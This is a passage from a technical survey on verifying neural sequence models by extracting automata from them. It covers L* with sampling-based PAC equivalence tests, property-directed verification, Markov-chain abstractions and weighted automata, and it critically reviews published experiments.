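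The digits network comes close to a real version of N. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the intended language. An extraction method that stopped there would have reported that the network was perfect. After another 85 seconds, the refinement procedure found that the network incorrectly accepted aca11. The network also accepted similar strings such as drxr11 but rejected others such as dnm11, so its behaviour depended on the letters, which should have been irrelevant.

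When time ran out, the hypothesis had 118 states. The intended language needs seven, counting the one for strings that no continuation can make valid. L* creates a state only when the network's answers require one, so the extra states come from the network's behaviour and not from a poor partition. Any automaton that matches the network exactly needs at least 118 states.

Weiss and colleagues could call these strings errors only because they knew the intended language. L* only found strings on which its hypotheses and the networks differed, and the networks classified many of these counterexamples correctly.

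### Replacing the equivalence query with random strings

The other substitute is the sampling test suggested by Angluin (1988). The learner draws strings at random, compares the hypothesis with the correct answers, and treats the first disagreement as a counterexample. If it finds none, it accepts the hypothesis. *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) brought this approach to neural networks. The approach needs only the network's accept-or-reject answers, not access to its hidden state.

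Counting the equivalence queries from i = 0, query i draws

nᵢ = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + (i + 1)·ln 2)

strings, rounded up. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first query needs up to 5,299 strings and the second up to 5,992. Each later query needs about 693 more.

The number of strings grows because every query is another chance to accept a bad hypothesis, one that disagrees with the network with probability ε or more. By the zero-failure bound, testing nᵢ strings keeps the chance of this at query i below δ/2ⁱ⁺¹. That is δ/2 for the first query, δ/4 for the second and so on, and the sum of these chances never exceeds δ. If every query used the 4,606 strings that suffice for a single test, each could accept a bad hypothesis with a probability of almost 1%, and the risk over 28 queries could reach about 25%. The number grows slowly enough that even the hundredth query needs only 73,920 strings.

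This gives a PAC guarantee. If learning ends with an accepted hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the hypothesis disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of the strings from the sampler. If the hypothesis also passes the inclusion check against a property, the network can violate that property only on strings where it disagrees with the hypothesis, so the violation probability is also at most ε. Testing the network directly gives the same bound from 4,606 strings, without learning an automaton. But learning one also provides a model that people can inspect and that the product search can explore for strings of any length.

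With the fair sampler from before, more than half of the strings contain 000, so the first hypothesis for N fails almost immediately. The counterexample will probably be longer than 000, which adds rows to the table, but the second hypothesis is still P. The second test draws 5,992 strings, and the chance that any of them begins with the trigger is about 1 in 4,600. L* therefore almost certainly stops at P without finding the fault. The PAC guarantee still holds, because P and N disagree with probability far below ε.

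With the sampler that tends to repeat symbols, about ten of the 5,992 strings would contain the complete trigger. Clustering would probably still lose the fault, but L* needs only one such string because every later hypothesis must agree with all the answers in the table.

### Why learning may never end

If the network's language is regular, the hypothesis gains states until it has as many as the smallest DFA for that language, and no counterexamples remain. No DFA recognizes a non-regular language, so a perfect equivalence query would always return another counterexample, however large the hypothesis becomes. The sampling test may still end the process by accepting a hypothesis whose errors are rare, but this is not guaranteed.

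Weiss and colleagues (2022) observed this with a network trained on the non-regular language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The extracted automata handled increasingly large n, up to about 20, before the 400 seconds ran out. By the end, L* took about a minute for each new hypothesis.

Extraction can be impractical even when the target language is regular. If a network has learned its task imperfectly, the automaton L* builds must also account for the network's irregular errors, which act like extra rules. On imperfect networks for ten-state languages over ten symbols, equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but repairing the table after a counterexample took more than 314 seconds at least once in every 1,000-second run. Some hypotheses for other networks exceeded 30,000 states. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000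 seconds improved fidelity only slightly.

### Bounded-L*

Mayr and Yovine's solution, Bounded-L*, limits the automaton's size. In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca analyse a version in which the user sets a maximum number of states. If the hypothesis reaches that maximum and its sampling test still finds a disagreement, the algorithm returns the hypothesis and the counterexample.

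Such an automaton has failed its last test, so the PAC guarantee with the original ε no longer applies. Mayr and colleagues prove that a weaker guarantee does, with a larger error tolerance that depends on how many strings in the last sample showed a disagreement. The reasoning extends the zero-failure bound. Suppose the last sample has n strings, of which k show a disagreement, and let e be the true probability of disagreement. Then some n − k of the strings all agree. Any particular set of n − k strings does so with probability (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(n, k) ways to choose the set, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. The chance of seeing k or fewer disagreements is therefore at most

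C(n, k)·(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ < C(n, k)·exp(−e(n − k)).

Setting the right side equal to the share of δ reserved for query i, which is δ/2ⁱ⁺¹, gives the new tolerance:

ε′ = (ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ) + (i + 1)·ln 2) / (n − k).

With k = 0 this is the original ε, apart from rounding.

Suppose a tester runs Bounded-L* on N with a maximum of four states and the sampler that tends to repeat symbols. The second hypothesis, P, reaches the maximum, and its test of 5,992 strings finds ten disagreements. Then, with 99% confidence, P and N disagree on at most ε′ ≈ 1.3% of the sampler's strings. The true rate of disagreement is 0.17%. With one disagreement in the test, ε′ would have been 0.25%, and with 100 it would have been 8.7%. For counts as high as 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter limit, 3.9% for the same sample and confidence.

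To use such a bound, the tester has to run the whole last sample instead of stopping at the first disagreement. The bound also measures only how often the automaton is wrong. In this example every disagreement is a violation of the property, and the tester would learn more about N from the string that Bounded-L* returns with P than from the 1.3%.

### Transformers and state-space models

Because the sampling version needs only the network's answers, it also applies to networks that aren't recurrent. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) applies it to a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. The learner extends L* from strings to trees, which can represent nesting that no DFA can, and uses the same growing sample sizes.

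Da Silva and Yovine compared two ways of answering membership queries. The first, taken from earlier work on RNNs, counts every unbalanced string as rejected without running the network. It finished after 136 membership queries with exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. The transformer itself does not follow that grammar. When they ran it on the 78 unbalanced strings that came up during learning, it accepted 33. The sampling test could not have revealed this, because it compared the hypothesis with the same automatic rejections.

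When the researchers put the transformer's real answers into the table, the tree automaton grew from 2 states to 53. The learner made 12,001 queries about unbalanced strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them. These figures don't give an error rate, because the algorithm chose the queries rather than drawing them at random. But they show that an assumption about which strings are worth querying can hide the errors a tester is looking for.

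State-space models, such as Mamba, are recurrent models that in their basic form update the hidden state by a linear rule. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) used L* to initialize these models rather than to extract automata from them. L* learned an automaton from a known finite machine, and that automaton supplied the starting weights for a model of a related, harder task. Models initialized this way reached 90% test accuracy an average of 243 passes through the data sooner than models that started with random weights.

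In a separate comparison on benchmark controllers, L* reproduced 77.3% of the machines perfectly, compared with 33.3% for state-space models trained from random weights. Every target was finite, so L* would have recovered them all with exact equivalence queries and enough time. Fishell and colleagues replaced the exact queries with random walks, which can miss a difference between the hypothesis and the machine.

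They also examined the hidden states of one trained model that had reproduced its machine's behaviour on every test sequence. When they grouped these states, the groups only partly matched the machine's real states, scoring 0.414 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The grouping used a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states, which may have caused some of the mismatch. If the mismatch also exists in the full hidden states, clustering would extract a poor automaton from a model that made no errors on the test sequences. L* would not have this problem, because it never uses the hidden states.

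## Checking the property while the automaton is learned

Learning an automaton from the whole network and checking the property afterwards can produce a very large automaton and spurious counterexamples. If the automaton passes the check, the result is only as reliable as the match between the automaton and the network.

In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) give an example in which extraction probably raised false alarms. They trained a network on 200,000 sequences of up to 16 events from a model of a car's cruise controller, and the network misclassified 0.09% of its test set. The property forbids a brake event unless an acceleration event has come before it. They ran Bounded-L*, the version of L* that limits the automaton's size, ten times with an error tolerance of 0.01 or 0.001. Three runs reached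 the 200-second time limit. The other seven produced automata that exceeded the size limit, and five of these violated the property.

For each of the five, the researchers generated two million random strings and found no forbidden string that both the automaton and the network accepted. By the zero-failure bound, such strings make up less than about 1.5 in a million of the sampler's output, with 95% confidence. Even a full PAC guarantee would not have prevented the false alarms, because it allows the automaton to disagree with the network on a fraction ε of the strings, and every violation the automaton predicts could belong to that fraction.

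### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues propose learning the language of violations, which are the strings that the network R accepts and the property P forbids, instead of L(R). To answer a membership query, the procedure runs R on the string, checks the string against P, and answers yes only if R accepts it and P rejects it. The property holds exactly when the language of violations is empty.

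On-the-fly checking checks the property P while the automaton is being learned. It only has to test individual strings against P, so P can be a context-free grammar, a short program or even another network.

If the learned automaton accepts no strings, the PAC guarantee limits the violation probability to ε, with confidence 1 − δ. If it accepts even one string, the property is certainly false, because L* creates an accepting state only when its table contains a string with the answer yes, meaning one that the network accepted and the property forbids. The learner could stop there, but if it continues, it produces an automaton that approximately describes the violations.

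An empty result, however, is no stronger than a pass from plain sampling. As long as every answer is no, the hypothesis is the one-state automaton that rejects everything, and testing it means drawing random strings and looking for a violation, as plain sampling does. If the test finds one, the result can no longer be empty. Learning therefore contributes only after random sampling has found a violation, apart from checking the few short strings in the initial table.

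This explains why the method was so fast on the cruise controller. All 15 runs passed, and even those with a tolerance of 0.0001 took half a second on average and tested 66,847 strings. All five attempts to extract an automaton from the whole network at that tolerance timed out.

It also means that on-the-fly checking misses the same faults as plain sampling. Under the fair sampler, N, the network with the hidden fault, almost certainly passes both checks. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the sampler that tends to repeat symbols would produce about nine violations in the first test. With enough further counterexamples, the learner would arrive at a 25-state automaton that accepts exactly the strings beginning with the trigger.

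### Brackets, server logs and DNA

Mayr and colleagues trained a network on 500,000 strings of round brackets and the letter c, and it classified all 50,000 test strings correctly. They then checked the network against the grammar that had generated the data. No run found a violation, even in the largest tests, which used about 240,000 strings.

A second network, for strings that also contain square brackets, had a test accuracy of 99.646%. With ε = δ = 0.005, one run out of five found strings that the network wrongly accepted, which proves that it breaks the grammar. The running times imply that the other four runs passed the network within a few hundredths of a second. Those passes are consistent with the failure, because a pass only limits violations to 0.5% of the sampler's strings.

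The researchers also trained a network on sequences from a model of a shopping site, deliberately including faulty ones in which a customer pays with an empty cart or pays twice in a row. On-the-fly checking found both faults, but the method is fastest when there are no violations to find. Learning an automaton for the violations took between about 100 and 430 seconds on average, compared with 8 to 36 seconds for extracting one from the whole network.

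Another network was part of a classifier for logs from Hadoop, a system that stores files across many computers. Each log is a sequence of messages, and there are 29 message types. The network estimates the probability of the whole sequence, and the classifier labels the log normal if that probability exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁷. On 33,600 test logs, the classifier never labelled an abnormal log as normal. But every on-the-fly run found logs that the classifier labelled normal even though they contained message types seen only in abnormal logs.

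The fixed threshold may be part of the reason. A log's probability is a product with one factor per message, so short logs tend to have higher probabilities. A log with a single message would still count as normal even if the network assigned that message a probability of one in a million. The test set consisted of real logs and may have included few that short.

The classifier passed the test of a second property, that a normal log contains at most five messages of types 4 and 21 combined. The smaller of the two test sizes was 600 random logs. If each log had 20 messages, with all 29 types equally likely, only about one log in 560 would contain more than five messages of those two types, so a test of 600 would have included about one log that could have violated the property.

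The last case concerns the TATA-box, a short stretch of DNA that helps mark where a cell starts to copy a gene. Mayr and colleagues trained a network to recognise 50-letter human DNA sequences that contain one. The property was a small Python program that counts the letters at six fixed positions and requires more A's and T's than C's and G's. The network passed every test. The largest test used 105,967 random sequences and took more than 14 minutes.

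Mayr and colleagues conclude that the network is a probably correct approximation of the property. The test supports only half of this claim, because it checked for wrong acceptances but not for wrong rejections. About 66% of random sequences fail the letter count, so the network had many chances to accept a forbidden one. But a network that rejected nearly all random DNA sequences would also have passed, and Mayr and colleagues do not report how many the network accepted.

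### Property-directed verification

A different approach is to learn the network's own language but check the property against every hypothesis, including the early ones. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed this in 1999 for hardware and software under the name black-box checking. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, adapt it to RNNs. Their procedure, property-directed verification, replaces the equivalence query of L* with two checks:

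1. Let L* make membership queries until it has a hypothesis H.
2. Use the product search to check whether L(H) ⊆ L(P).
3. If the search finds a string that H accepts and P rejects, run the network on it. If the network accepts the string too, report it as a counterexample and stop. Otherwise it is spurious, so give it to L* to correct H and return to step 1.
4. If the search finds no such string, draw random strings and look for one that the network accepts and H rejects. If there is one, give it to L* and return to step 1.
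5. If there is none, report "Property satisfied".

Spurious counterexamples are useful here because each one reveals an error in the hypothesis with a single run of the network. The random test in step 4 takes much more computation, and the procedure reaches it only when the hypothesis satisfies the property.

On N, the product search rejects the first hypothesis, which accepts every string, and returns 000. L* needs this counterexample to reach P, and here it comes from the property check, without random sampling. P trivially satisfies the property, so the procedure moves on to the random test. Under the fair sampler, this test almost certainly finds nothing, and the procedure reports that N satisfies the property.

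The product search can't find this fault until the hypothesis includes it, because the search only returns strings that the hypothesis accepts. N's answers to short strings don't reveal the trigger either. With the sampler that repeats symbols, the random test would find a string with the trigger, and L* would add the fault to its next hypothesis. The product search would then return twenty 1s followed by 000, without the extra symbols that a random string usually has.

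In that case, the procedure does unnecessary work, because the random string is already a violation but step 4 doesn't compare it with the property. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, check the system's response to every membership query against the property as soon as it arrives. This reduced the number of queries by about 5%. They suggest doing the same for the test queries, which would catch N's fault immediately.

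### The guarantee

A reported counterexample is always genuine, since the network has accepted it and the property forbids it. The guarantee for a pass has a two-line proof:

- L(H) ⊆ L(P), so every string that the network accepts and P rejects is also one that the network accepts and H rejects.
- The random test shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that strings of the latter kind have a total probability below ε, so violations do too.

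The argument holds even if H wrongly accepts many strings, as long as P permits them all. The hypothesis therefore doesn't have to match the network closely, which helps keep it small.

The proof covers only the final random test. The implementation accounts for the earlier tests by using the growing sample sizes from PAC learning. Like L*, the procedure is not guaranteed to end.

In their conference paper, *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky and colleagues corrected the swapped ε and δ in the preprint's sample-size formula. The journal version's algorithm is also correct, but one of the proofs still contains the swap.

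### Finding faults before learning is complete

Pellen and colleagues measured how much checking every hypothesis helps, using 77 models of real communication protocols and controllers, none of them neural networks. On average, finding a violation took 3.4% of the queries needed when they checked only the final model. Most of the saving was in test queries, which fell to 1.9%, while the queries for building the hypotheses fell to 27.2%.

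Even a very incomplete model can be enough to find a violation. One industrial controller has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with 29 states on average revealed violations of five of its 17 properties. Across the 30 controllers in this group, the method found 94% of the violations, although it often could not learn the full model.

These experiments measure how quickly the method finds faults, not how much work a pass takes. In most of them, Pellen and colleagues stopped testing once the hypothesis was correct, which they could recognise because they had the true model. A tester working with an unfamiliar network never knows whether the hypothesis is correct.

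### Comparison on 138 properties

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared property-directed verification of RNNs with plain sampling and with extracting an automaton first. They generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols, and trained an LSTM on each until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. They derived up to five properties from each DFA by making some of its rejecting states accepting, so a network that had learned its DFA perfectly would satisfy them all. Every run used ε = δ = 0.0005 and a ten-minute limit.

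| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average queries to the network | Average length of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 | 111 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 | 11 |

Extracting first was by far the worst approach. Its final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for property-directed verification.

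The comparison with sampling is closer than the average times suggest. Plain sampling needed 16.6 million strings for a pass, so its 16 runs without a violation almost certainly reached the time limit. If the averages cover all 138 runs, these 16 contribute about 70 seconds of sampling's 92-second average, and the other 122 averaged about 25 seconds. That is close to the 21-second average for property-directed verification. The first random test in property-directed verification needs only 16,588 strings.

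The same figures imply that some of the passes were wrong. Property-directed verification missed at least 13 of the violations that sampling found. Its runs averaged 21 seconds, so at most four can have lasted the full ten minutes. At least nine of the 13 must therefore have ended with "Property satisfied", although the network violated the property. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows violations with a total probability of up to one in 2,000.

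Sampling found the most violations in this experiment, although Khmelnitsky and colleagues write that it does not work well in practice, citing Weiss and colleagues. Weiss and colleagues found that sampling did poorly on networks that accept only a tiny share of random strings, such as those trained to recognize balanced brackets. Networks trained on random DFAs probably accept a much larger share, which makes random testing easier.

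### Choosing strings for the random test

The journal version adds a comparison of three ways to choose strings for step 4. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the comparison on the same benchmarks, but on a slower computer and with a five-minute limit.

| Source of the strings | Violations found | Average time | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 94 | 89 s | 14,647 |
| The hypothesis | 109 | 37.6 s | 12,857 |
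| A search guided by the network's score | 30 | 176.6 s | 34,260 |

The best method drew both accepted and rejected strings from the current hypothesis and tried to avoid repeats. However, the guarantee no longer applies when the check passes, because it requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, and these draws depend on the hypothesis and on one another.

The guided search extended strings whose score was close to the threshold between rejection and acceptance, on the theory that they might lead to violations. It did much worse than random symbols. Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude that their scoring function did not steer the search towards likely mistakes. The result also suggests that a nearly accepting score is a poor sign that a string is close to a violation. Splitting methods face the same difficulty with N.

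### Faults that repeat in a loop

A counterexample from an automaton can lead to a family of others. In one experiment, property-directed verification found that a network wrongly accepted abcee. In the hypothesis automaton, abce leads back to the starting state, so the network might also wrongly accept strings that repeat abce any number of times before the final e. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested every number of repetitions from 1 to 100, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings.

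They automated this search for what they call faulty flows. The program splits a counterexample at every point and looks up the pair of states that the hypothesis and the property have reached there. For any loop that leads back to this pair, it inserts up to 100 repetitions into the counterexample and runs the network on each result. If more than 20 of the 100 strings are violations, it reports a faulty flow. It reported one for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

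The hypothesis predicts a violation for every number of repetitions, since both automata return to the same states each time. The network's hidden vector may not return to exactly the same value, so 100 confirmed violations don't prove that every number of repetitions causes one. But an engineer can learn more about what the network has learned wrongly from such a pattern than from a random string of 111 symbols.

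### Contact sequences

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tried the three methods on networks that might help to trace infections. Their data recorded when people met in places such as schools, workplaces and a hospital. In a valid sequence, an infection could have passed from each person to the next, so the meetings must occur in chronological order. The property required only that each person had met the next at some point.

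All seven networks violated the property, although their average test accuracy was 99%. Sampling took 0.48 seconds on average, and property-directed verification took 0.41 seconds. Extracting an automaton before checking the property took 656 seconds and produced automata with 124 states on average, whereas two states were enough for property-directed verification in every case.

The counterexamples from the automata all had length 2, while those from sampling averaged about 13. One sampled counterexample of length 71 accounts for most of this average, and the other six had lengths from 2 to 7. Khmelnitsky and colleagues value the short ones because they show directly which false contacts a network has produced.

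But the valid paths in the training data had lengths between 5 and 15, so the networks were probably never trained on a sequence as short as these counterexamples. The violations are real, but they may result from the unfamiliar lengths rather than from what the networks learned about the contacts. Checking the property only on sequences of at least five people would separate the two explanations.

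### Certifying robustness

The same procedure can check robustness. The tester starts with a string that the network accepts and requires the network to accept every string within distance r of it. For the usual distances, including edit distance, these neighbours form a regular language, so a DFA can describe them. The check is then an inclusion like the others, with the roles of acceptance and rejection swapped.

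Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on four languages, with strings of 50 to 500 symbols, r from 1 to 5, and ε = δ = 0.01. One language consists of all strings of even length, and the permitted changes are substitutions, which don't alter the length. Two others model a communication protocol and a shopping site, and the permitted changes insert a dummy symbol. These changes never alter the correct label, so neighbouring strings should always have the same label.

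All the networks had 100% accuracy, and every method certified them as robust. On the two simplest languages, property-directed verification took 15.7 seconds on average, sampling random changes to the string took 24.0 seconds, and sampling from an automaton for the neighbours took 32.5 seconds. Because every network passed, the experiment compares only the methods' speed, not how well they find adversarial strings.

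The paper's formal definition of robustness is also too weak for single strings. It requires the misclassified neighbours to have a total probability below ε, but the only distribution the paper defines covers all strings. A string of 50 symbols over a two-letter alphabet has about 2.4 million neighbours within five substitutions, which is only about two in a billion of the strings of that length. With ε = 0.01, a network that misclassified every neighbour would still count as robust. The guarantee is meaningful only if the probability refers to strings drawn from the neighbours, as they were in the two sampling methods in the comparison.

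### Certain failures and statistical passes

Both on-the-fly checking and property-directed verification can prove that a network violates a property, but neither can prove that it satisfies one. No method can confirm every property that an RNN satisfies. If a network violates a property, running it on all strings in order of length will eventually reveal a violation. If another method could eventually confirm every property that holds, running the two side by side would always determine whether a network satisfies a property. For the property that forbids every string, this would decide whether the network accepts any string, which Bollig proves no algorithm can do for every RNN.

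This result doesn't rule out certainty about particular networks or more limited questions. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, study transformers that generate a sequence one symbol at a time. For a given input, they follow all the likely continuations and add up the probability of the branches they drop. If the remaining branches contain no violation and the dropped ones have a total probability of 2%, the model violates the property on that input with probability at most 2%. A violation in the remaining branches proves a fault. Finding none doesn't prove the model correct, but the 2% limit is certain, whereas a limit from random sampling has a chance δ of being wrong.

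## Extracting probabilistic models and controllers

A DFA either accepts or rejects a string, but many recurrent networks produce more detailed outputs. A controller chooses among several actions at every step, and a sentiment classifier might give a film review an 85% chance of being positive. Using a threshold to turn such probabilities into accept or reject loses the difference between 51% and 99%. Slimi and colleagues consider DFAs well suited to deterministic behaviour, and weighted or probabilistic automata better at capturing probabilistic dynamics.

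A Markov chain also keeps the moves between hidden states that the majority rule discards. It gives every recorded move a probability that depends only on the current state.

### A Markov chain of hidden states

Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar*, build such a chain in four steps:

1. Run the network on its training inputs and record the hidden vectors.
2. Find the directions in which the vectors vary most, using principal component analysis, and keep only the first k of them.
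3. Divide each of these k axes into m equal intervals, which gives mᵏ cells.
4. For each pair of cells, divide the number of moves from the first to the second by the number of all moves out of the first.

One of the networks, a speech recogniser, has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, but with k = 3 and m = 10 there are only 1,000 cells. The drawback is that step 2 discards directions in which the vectors vary little, and a fault may depend on one of them.

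Suppose a network's hidden states fall into three cells: a safe cell S, a warning cell W and a bad cell X. A tester who stops each run on reaching X records these moves:

| From | To S | To W | To X | Estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 720 | 80 | 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 |
| W | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |

Let sₙ and wₙ be the probabilities of reaching X within n steps from S and from W. Both are 0 for n = 0, and then

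sₙ = 0.9·sₙ₋₁ + 0.1·wₙ₋₁

wₙ = 0.7·sₙ₋₁ + 0.2·wₙ₋₁ + 0.1.

From S, the probability is 0 after one step, 0.01 after two and 0.021 after three. After 20 steps it is about 0.19.

This calculation is exact for the chain, but the chain's probabilities are estimates. The tester saw no move from S to X in 800 attempts, so the chain gives that move a probability of zero. If the attempts were independent, the zero-failure bound would put the probability at no more than 0.37% with 95% confidence. Using that figure in the chain raises the 20-step result from 0.19 to 0.25. The chain's probabilities also depend on the sampler.

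### When the past matters

The chain's next step depends only on its current cell, but two hidden vectors in the same cell can have different futures. For example, the network N wrongly accepts strings that begin with a trigger of twenty 1s followed by 000. In a test of N with the sampler that tends to repeat symbols, one cell could contain the hidden states after 00 and another could contain those after the complete trigger.

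The chain keeps the few moves from the first cell to the second, which the majority rule discarded, so it correctly shows that the network can reach the bad cell. But it gives such a move a probability below 1% regardless of the earlier input, while the true probability is 0 after 00 alone and 1 after twenty 1s and 00. The chain therefore raises a false alarm about the string 000 and greatly understates the danger of the trigger.

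Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, allow one cluster to become several states of the automaton. They replace each hidden vector with the label of its cluster, so every run becomes a sequence of labels ending in the network's answer. They arrange these sequences in a tree and merge two nodes only if both have the same last label and similar probabilities for everything that can follow. They start with two clusters and add more until the automaton reaches the user's required fidelity.

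For balanced parentheses, six clusters became 26 states. Dong and colleagues explain that a cluster can behave differently depending on what came before it, which a simple Markov chain cannot capture. For IMDB film reviews, ten clusters became 1,505 states, although the researchers suspect that the learning algorithm failed to converge.

They compared their automata with DFAs that keep only the most frequent transitions:

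| Data | Fidelity, probabilistic automaton | Fidelity, DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars | 94% | 64% |
| Balanced parentheses | 85% | 55% |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 89% | 64% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 96% | 62% |

The partition-refinement method of Weiss and colleagues did about three percentage points better on the artificial languages, but it timed out on the reviews because its alphabet would have been the whole vocabulary, more than 20,000 words even for the smaller set of reviews. A probabilistic version of L* that Weiss and colleagues published in 2019 failed on the reviews for the same reason.

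These fidelity figures are less impressive than they look. The automaton classifies a review by following the clusters that the network's hidden states pass through, rather than by reading the words, so the network has to be run first. The last hidden state already determines the network's answer, so two clusters that separated positive final states from negative ones would give perfect fidelity even if the automaton's transitions were all wrong.

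The product search can't check such an automaton against a property of the input, because its transitions have cluster labels instead of words, so a path through it doesn't give a string to test. The transitions in DeepStellar's chain have no input labels either.

### Detecting attacks and guiding tests

Researchers have mostly used these models for other purposes, such as recognising adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. DeepStellar compares an input with a reference input by dividing the number of cells that both visit by the number that either visits. For recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", the result is 0.71. If an altered picture of a panda makes the network answer "gorilla", its path should have less in common with the paths of gorilla pictures than those paths have with each other.

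In *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, Du, Xie and colleagues report best results of 97% for image classifiers and 89% for the speech recogniser. They call this accuracy, but the table gives the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one, for which guessing would score 50%. The results also depend heavily on the partition. On speech, comparing visited cells scored 89% with ten intervals per axis and 50% with eighty, probably because the cells were then so small that different recordings shared hardly any.

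Dong and colleagues instead use their automaton's probabilities. An altered text usually only just crosses the boundary between two labels, so they divide the probability of the network's label by that of the alternatives and treat a text with a low ratio as suspicious. For one review, the automaton gave 84.6% for positive and 15.4% for negative, a ratio of 5.5. On the same scale as DeepStellar's detector, this method scored about 85% on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 93% on IMDB. Automata with higher fidelity were not consistently better at detecting altered texts.

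The second use is to guide testing. DeepStellar repeatedly alters test inputs in ways that shouldn't change the correct label, and keeps any altered input that makes the network visit a new cell or make a new transition. Du and colleagues tried this on an LSTM that classifies handwritten digits, and compared the method with random testing and DeepTest, which unrolls the network and tracks its neurons.

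| What guides the test | Cells covered | Transitions covered | Adversarial images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cells | 98% | 53% | 87,596 |
| New transitions | 98% | 96% | 41,614 |
| Nothing (random) | 86% | 74% | 2,219 |
| DeepTest | 65% | 26% | 300 |

Testing guided by new cells found almost 40 times as many adversarial images as random testing, though only about 3.5 times as many on a GRU. But the table gives little reason to use transition coverage to measure how thorough a test was. Random testing covered more transitions than testing guided by new cells but found far fewer faults, and the test with the highest transition coverage found only half as many faults as the test that found the most.

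*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimates robustness with a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain whose moves also depend on the input. It defines robustness at one word as the probability that the network's output stays the same when that word changes at random. For example, if the word "that" in a review becomes "the", "that" or "this" with equal probability, and only "the" changes the output, the robustness is 2/3.

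Marble measures robustness on training inputs and stores the results in the model, assuming that the same word in a similar context is about equally robust. It compares the stored estimates with direct sampling and splits cells until the two are close enough. On six networks for classifying news titles, toxic comments and sentiment, Marble took 0.03 seconds per input, compared with 52.8 minutes for the verifier POPQORN. It also ranked inputs better, since attacks succeeded more often on the inputs Marble rated least robust than on those POPQORN rated least robust.

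Marble is faster than POPQORN partly because it gives an estimate, which relies on new inputs resembling the training data, whereas POPQORN computes guaranteed bounds. Marble also does its slow computation in advance, when it builds the model.

More recent tools continue in this direction. *DeepCover* (2024) uses features of an extracted state machine to predict how likely a deployed network is to be wrong on its current input. *LUNA* (2023) applies the approach to large language models. Du and colleagues left verifying properties on DeepStellar's chain to future work.

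### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton gives each string a number. Every state carries a weight, and each symbol a has a matrix M(a) that updates all the weights at once. With a row vector α of starting weights and a column vector β of final ones, the output for a string is

f(a₁a₂…aₙ) = α·M(a₁)·M(a₂)·…·M(aₙ)·β.

For example, suppose two states both start with weight 1. Reading a 0 changes nothing, reading a 1 halves the second weight, and the output is the first weight minus the second. After the string 101, the weights are 1 and 1/4, so the output is 3/4. The output for a string with j 1s is 1 − (1/2)ʲ. No DFA can compute this function, because it has infinitely many possible outputs. A DFA is the special case in which one state has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0.

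In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) learn weighted automata with Balle and Mohri's extension of L*. The observation table contains numbers, and it is closed if every lower row is a weighted sum of upper rows, whereas L* requires each lower row to equal an upper row. In practice a network's outputs are slightly noisy, so the algorithm checks this only approximately.

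As with L*, the hard part is finding a string on which the hypothesis is wrong. Okudono and colleagues use regression to predict the automaton's weights from the network's hidden vector. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the most promising string from a queue, starting with the empty string. If the outputs of the network and the automaton differ by at least 0.05, return the string as a counterexample.
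2. Otherwise, update the regression if its predictions no longer fit the strings tested so far.
3. If more than M tested strings have nearly the same predicted weights as this one, don't extend it.
4. If not, add each of its one-symbol extensions to the queue. They get a higher priority the further the string's predicted weights are from those of other tested strings.

The search may never end, because the predicted weights can stay so scattered that step 3 never applies. In the experiments, Okudono and colleagues therefore also accepted the automaton as soon as the next string in the queue had more than 20 symbols. With this limit, the search could not find the fault in N, whose shortest violation has 23 symbols.

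They tested the method on LSTMs trained to imitate random weighted automata with outputs between 0 and 1. When the training strings were uniformly random, the extracted automata had a mean squared error of about 0.00044 with M = 5, or a typical error of about 0.02. Trying strings in order of length was slightly more accurate and took about the same time. When the training data excluded certain patterns, the regression search with M = 2 was the most accurate.

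Okudono and colleagues think the smaller M helped by keeping the search away from strings unlike the training data, on which the network's erratic behaviour would only mislead the learner. Avoiding such strings makes sense if the goal is a compact model of normal behaviour, but it can be a drawback for verification because the network's worst mistakes may well be on unfamiliar strings.

A small average error, like high fidelity, can hide a rare fault. If N output 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", P's mean squared error under the fair sampler would be about 1/12,000 of the error in these experiments.

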